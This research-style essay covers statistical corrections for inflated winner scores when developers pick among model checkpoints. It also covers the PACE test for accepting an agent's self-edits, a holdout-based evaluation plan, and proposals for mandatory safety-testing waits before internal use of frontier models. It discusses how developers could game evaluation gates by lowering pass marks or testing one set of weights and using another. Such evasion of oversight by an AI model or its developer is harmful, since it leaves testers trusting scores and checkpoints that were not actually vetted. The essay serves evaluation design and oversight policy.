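With 16 checkpoints, this estimate is very rough. If the true reliability is 0.2, the estimate will fall between 0 and 0.56 in about 95% of pools. *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials* estimates the spread from the data and applies this kind of shrinkage to the winning treatment in a drug trial. The RULER correction for leaderboards addresses the same inflation by resampling tasks.

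A final check on fresh questions needs no such estimate, and it removed the average bias in Hu and Tang's experiments. The questions reserved for this check can't be used to help choose the winner, though a reusable holdout can allow the same questions to be used for more checks.

### How drug trials correct the winner's result

The last stage of a trial alone gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's result because the selection is over by then. But that stage may include only a small share of the patients, and patient data is too valuable for researchers to ignore the early stages.

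Statisticians can do better by starting from the pooled average. Many combinations of early and late results would produce the same pooled average. They consider only the combinations in which the same treatment would still have won the first stage, and calculate the average late result across them. For a trial with two stages, this gives

corrected score = pooled score − *d* × φ(*W*)/Φ(*W*)

where *d* = *e*₂²/√(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) and *W* = (pooled score − runner-up's first score) × √(*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/*e*₁². Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the standard errors of the two stages, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of a point.

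For the checkpoint that scored 74% and then 71%, with standard errors of 2 points and 1 point, the correction depends on the runner-up's first-round score. If the runner-up scored 73%, the correction is 0.6 points, which lowers the estimate from 71.6% to 71.0%. If the runner-up scored 68%, the correction is only 0.02 points, because a checkpoint that was 6 points ahead probably didn't need luck to win, whereas one that won narrowly may have.

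Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. Bowden and Glimm simulated a trial in which three treatments all had no effect. Each treatment still in the trial was given to 100 patients in the first stage, 50 in the second and 25 in the third. The table shows how far the estimates for the winner were from the truth. (Individual patients' results had a standard deviation of about 7.)

| Estimate | Average bias | Typical error |
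|---|---|---|
| All stages pooled, no correction | +0.41 | 0.59 |
| Corrected, unbiased | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Corrected, with a small bias left in | +0.04 | 0.83 |
| Final stage only | 0.00 | 1.41 |

The uncorrected estimate was the closest to the truth despite its bias, although its error grew faster than the others' as the number of treatments increased. A developer that wants a rough idea of the winner's quality could therefore use the pooled score. The bias matters more when the developer compares the winner with an incumbent that did not go through the same selection.

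Drug researchers rarely make these corrections. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues, 2023) found that only two of 22 trials with several treatments and stages reported a corrected estimate. The US Food and Drug Administration advises researchers to plan the correction in advance.

A trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis shows why a team should choose its correction method in advance. In the trial, 29% of patients on the extract got relief, compared with 16% on a placebo. The uncorrected difference was 13.7 percentage points, while six standard corrections gave estimates from 12.8 to 19.1. They differed mainly because some aim to be right on average over all possible trials and others only over trials that continue past the first look at the data. A team that chose its method after seeing these estimates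 could pick the one that made the treatment look best.

### Stopping rules that allow repeated looks

Alpha spending lets a team check a test's results several times without raising the overall false-positive rate. Alpha is the false-positive rate the team accepts, often 5%, and the team decides in advance how much of it to use at each check. For example, it might use 1% halfway through and the other 4% at the end.

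The O'Brien–Fleming rule spends very little early on, when there is the least data. With *K* evenly spaced looks, the team stops at look *k* if the difference, measured in standard errors, is at least

*C* × √(*K*/*k*)

where *C* is set to give the chosen overall error rate. Robertson and colleagues apply the rule to the cannabis trial, which had two looks. The thresholds were 2.80 and 1.98. At the first look the difference was 2.54 standard errors, which would have been significant in a trial with a single look but was not enough to stop this one. At the second look it was 2.72, which was enough. The final threshold is barely higher than the 1.96 that a single look would require, so the early look cost little.

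Alpha spending requires a planned total amount of data, which a developer that keeps producing candidates doesn't have. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter how often the team checks the results or when it stops. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) used one to decide when an AI agent should accept a change to its own instructions.

PACE works like a series of bets. The new version and the incumbent answer the same questions, and PACE ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1. On each of the other questions, it bets half its current wealth that the new version is the one that got it right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. PACE accepts the new version when the wealth reaches 20, and rejects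 it if the questions run out first. Eight wins in a row from the start are enough, but with one loss it takes ten wins.

ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance, which keeps any version that scores higher. The agents were Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and each reused its 40 selection questions in every round. In one experiment on school maths, the starting instructions included a harmful line, so there was one large improvement to find. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy on separate questions by 57 points. Greedy acceptance made 3.4 changes per run, of which 42% did not really help. PACE made only the useful change and used 18% fewer evaluations.

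In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the agents' answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made almost no changes, and accuracy stayed about the same.

A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring real evidence rather than from being able to stop at any time. Hu and Tang found that stricter acceptance rules did no better than greedy acceptance over whole runs. The results may differ because ZayxShawn planted an improvement so large that a strict rule was very unlikely to reject it. When ZayxShawn reduced the improvement to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 and greedy acceptance captured all 18.

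The size of the bet also limits what PACE can detect. With a stake of one half, the wealth tends to grow only if the new checkpoint wins more than 63% of the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. Suppose the checkpoint is truly 2 points better than the incumbent and such questions make up 15% of the total. The checkpoint then wins only 57% of them, so PACE would usually reject it no matter how many questions were available. Staking a tenth of the wealth would let PACE detect the improvement, but the wealth would typically take about 2,400 questions to reach 20.

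PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately. If a developer tests 100 candidates that are no better than the incumbent, it would accept up to five of them on average. The guarantee also doesn't fully cover candidates that the developer designed using earlier results on the same questions.

### A plan for 16 checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 16 checkpoints, an incumbent, and a budget of 32,000 answers. As before, the checkpoints' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a score on 500 questions has a standard error of 2 points. The plan below modifies sequential halving by replacing the last round with a final check.

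| Step | Who is tested | Questions each | Answers used | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | All 16 checkpoints | 500 | 8,000 | The best 8 stay, and 2 of the other 8 return at random |
| Round 2 | 10 checkpoints | 800 | 8,000 | The best 4 stay, judged on all 1,300 answers |
| Round 3 | 4 checkpoints | 2,000 | 8,000 | The best one wins, judged on all 3,300 answers |
| Final check | Winner and incumbent | 4,000 | 8,000 | The winner passes if it leads by at least 1 point |

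The first round provides too little evidence to justify a large cut, so it removes at most half of the pool. The third round has the most questions per checkpoint because the finalists are likely to be close. Pooling its answers with those from earlier rounds means the final choice is based on 3,300 questions per finalist instead of 2,000.

By a normal approximation, the winner's true lead over the average checkpoint would be about 1.3 points. Dividing the same 24,000 selection answers equally among all 16 checkpoints would give a lead of about 1.2. Using the remaining 8,000 answers for another round of halving would raise it to about 1.4, so reserving them for the final check lowers quality by roughly 0.1 points. But the final check gives the developer a score it can trust. The winner's pooled score would be about 0.8 points too high, a large error when the winner may be only a point or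 two better than the incumbent.

The check needs about 4,000 questions to be useful. If both models answer the same 4,000 questions and exactly one model is right on 15% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points. A winner that is no better than the incumbent then passes about 5% of the time, and one that is 2 points better passes about 95% of the time. With only 500 questions, the required lead would have to be 2.8 points to keep the false-pass rate at 5%, and a model that is 2 points better would pass only 31% of the time.

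If the winner fails, the developer shouldn't test the runner-up on the same 4,000 questions, because a second attempt makes it more likely that a model passes by luck. The developer could instead set aside a second batch of questions for the runner-up in advance, or keep the incumbent.

If the models in each round answer the same questions, the plan requires 7,300 different questions. Sharing questions would also make the comparisons more precise than assumed here. The right numbers depend on how much the checkpoints differ. If they are nearly identical, most of the selection questions are wasted, and the developer would do better to pick one checkpoint early and use more questions to check it.

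This plan measures only one quality. Before choosing a winner, the developer could run safety evaluations with a fixed threshold on all four finalists. If one fails, the developer can choose from the others.

### Fix the rules first and publish the count

The plan protects against luck only if the developer follows it. A developer that lowers the pass mark after seeing the scores, or adds another attempt, brings back the errors the plan was meant to prevent. Writing down the pass mark, the number of looks and the number of attempts beforehand uses no test items.

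The drawback is that a fixed plan is rigid. A test may turn out to be faulty, as when OpenAI misconfigured HealthBench, and it would be foolish to keep a wrong score just because the plan required it. The developer can still change the plan, but it should say what it changed and whether it had already seen the results.

Publishing the number of candidates and failed attempts would let outsiders estimate how much luck contributed to a score. The count alone isn't enough, because nearly identical checkpoints that answer the same questions share much of their luck.

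A published count could also make careful developers look bad. In the earlier example of 500-question tests, the best of 80 checkpoints has a more inflated score than the best of four, but it is also truly better by about 0.6 points. A developer that tests many candidates could protect its reputation by publishing the winner's score on fresh questions alongside the count.

### How long should a model wait before internal use?

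Testers need enough time to carry out a good plan. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposed a minimum testing period before a developer may use a new model internally. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. Its staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The period would start at ten days and might increase to 90, because some problems appear only over long tasks or when many copies of a model work together.

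The rule would cover any model family with a checkpoint substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident.

A fixed waiting period prevents developers from shortening the last test to meet a launch date, and the hash stops them from testing one version and using another. Developers could also file several finalists at once. Suppose each has a 25% chance of failing a ten-day review. A developer that files one at a time would wait about 13 days on average for a pass. If it filed four together and their results were independent, all four would fail only 0.4% of the time. Checkpoints from the same training run probably share flaws, so the real figure would be higher, and four reviews cost four times as much as one.

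Ten calendar days is short by existing standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The longest access it documents for a recent model was to GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release and actively tested for three weeks.

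Anthropic adopted a different kind of wait on 30 November. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models' capabilities until 14 days after training it, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The company calls this an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors.

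This is a delay rather than a gate, because the model doesn't have to pass anything before the 14 days end. It also covers only capabilities research, while annawang's proposal would block all internal use except safety testing. Still, METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and an outside review of that length would just fit within the 14 days.

Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes the gap between this and Anthropic's own wait, and reports that the company may lengthen it over time. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

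Forecasts suggest that the waits would slow AI progress by weeks or months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait kept in place throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used Lifland's group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These forecasts don't estimate how many more flaws testers would find in the extra time.

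### What more gates would cost

The most obvious drawback of adding gates is delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying the company had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited staff use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic had specific reasons for those delays, but a gate that every model must wait for also holds up models with nothing wrong.

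With more gates, developers also wrongly reject more good models. The added gates provide almost no extra protection if none of them tests for the flaw that matters.

Withholding a useful model can also do harm. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that public use helps society understand what AI can do, gives outside researchers better models to study, and keeps advanced AI from being limited to a few companies. Giving access only to selected partners would provide some of these benefits, but not broad public awareness. The essay accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release could help competitors speed up AI research.

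Gates that apply only to public release also widen the gap between what a company's staff can use and what everyone else can. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart of Anthropic models to estimate that this gap averaged about 5 points on a capability index from late February to late September 2026, or roughly two months of progress at the recent rate. Brinton would restrict companies to publicly released models for their own AI research. That would remove the reason to hold a model back from the public while using it to build the next one, but it could push a company to release a model too soon.

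METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, but it also wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier in development and to forecast capabilities better before training starts. This is mainly an argument for moving gates earlier, and a developer could follow it without adding many new ones.

Rules can also discourage testing. annawang considered making the wait block further training as well as internal use, but rejected this partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Research ideas would also pile up during the wait and could lead to a sudden jump afterwards. In the version annawang prefers, training can continue while testers examine an earlier checkpoint, so an extra test doesn't delay the next model.
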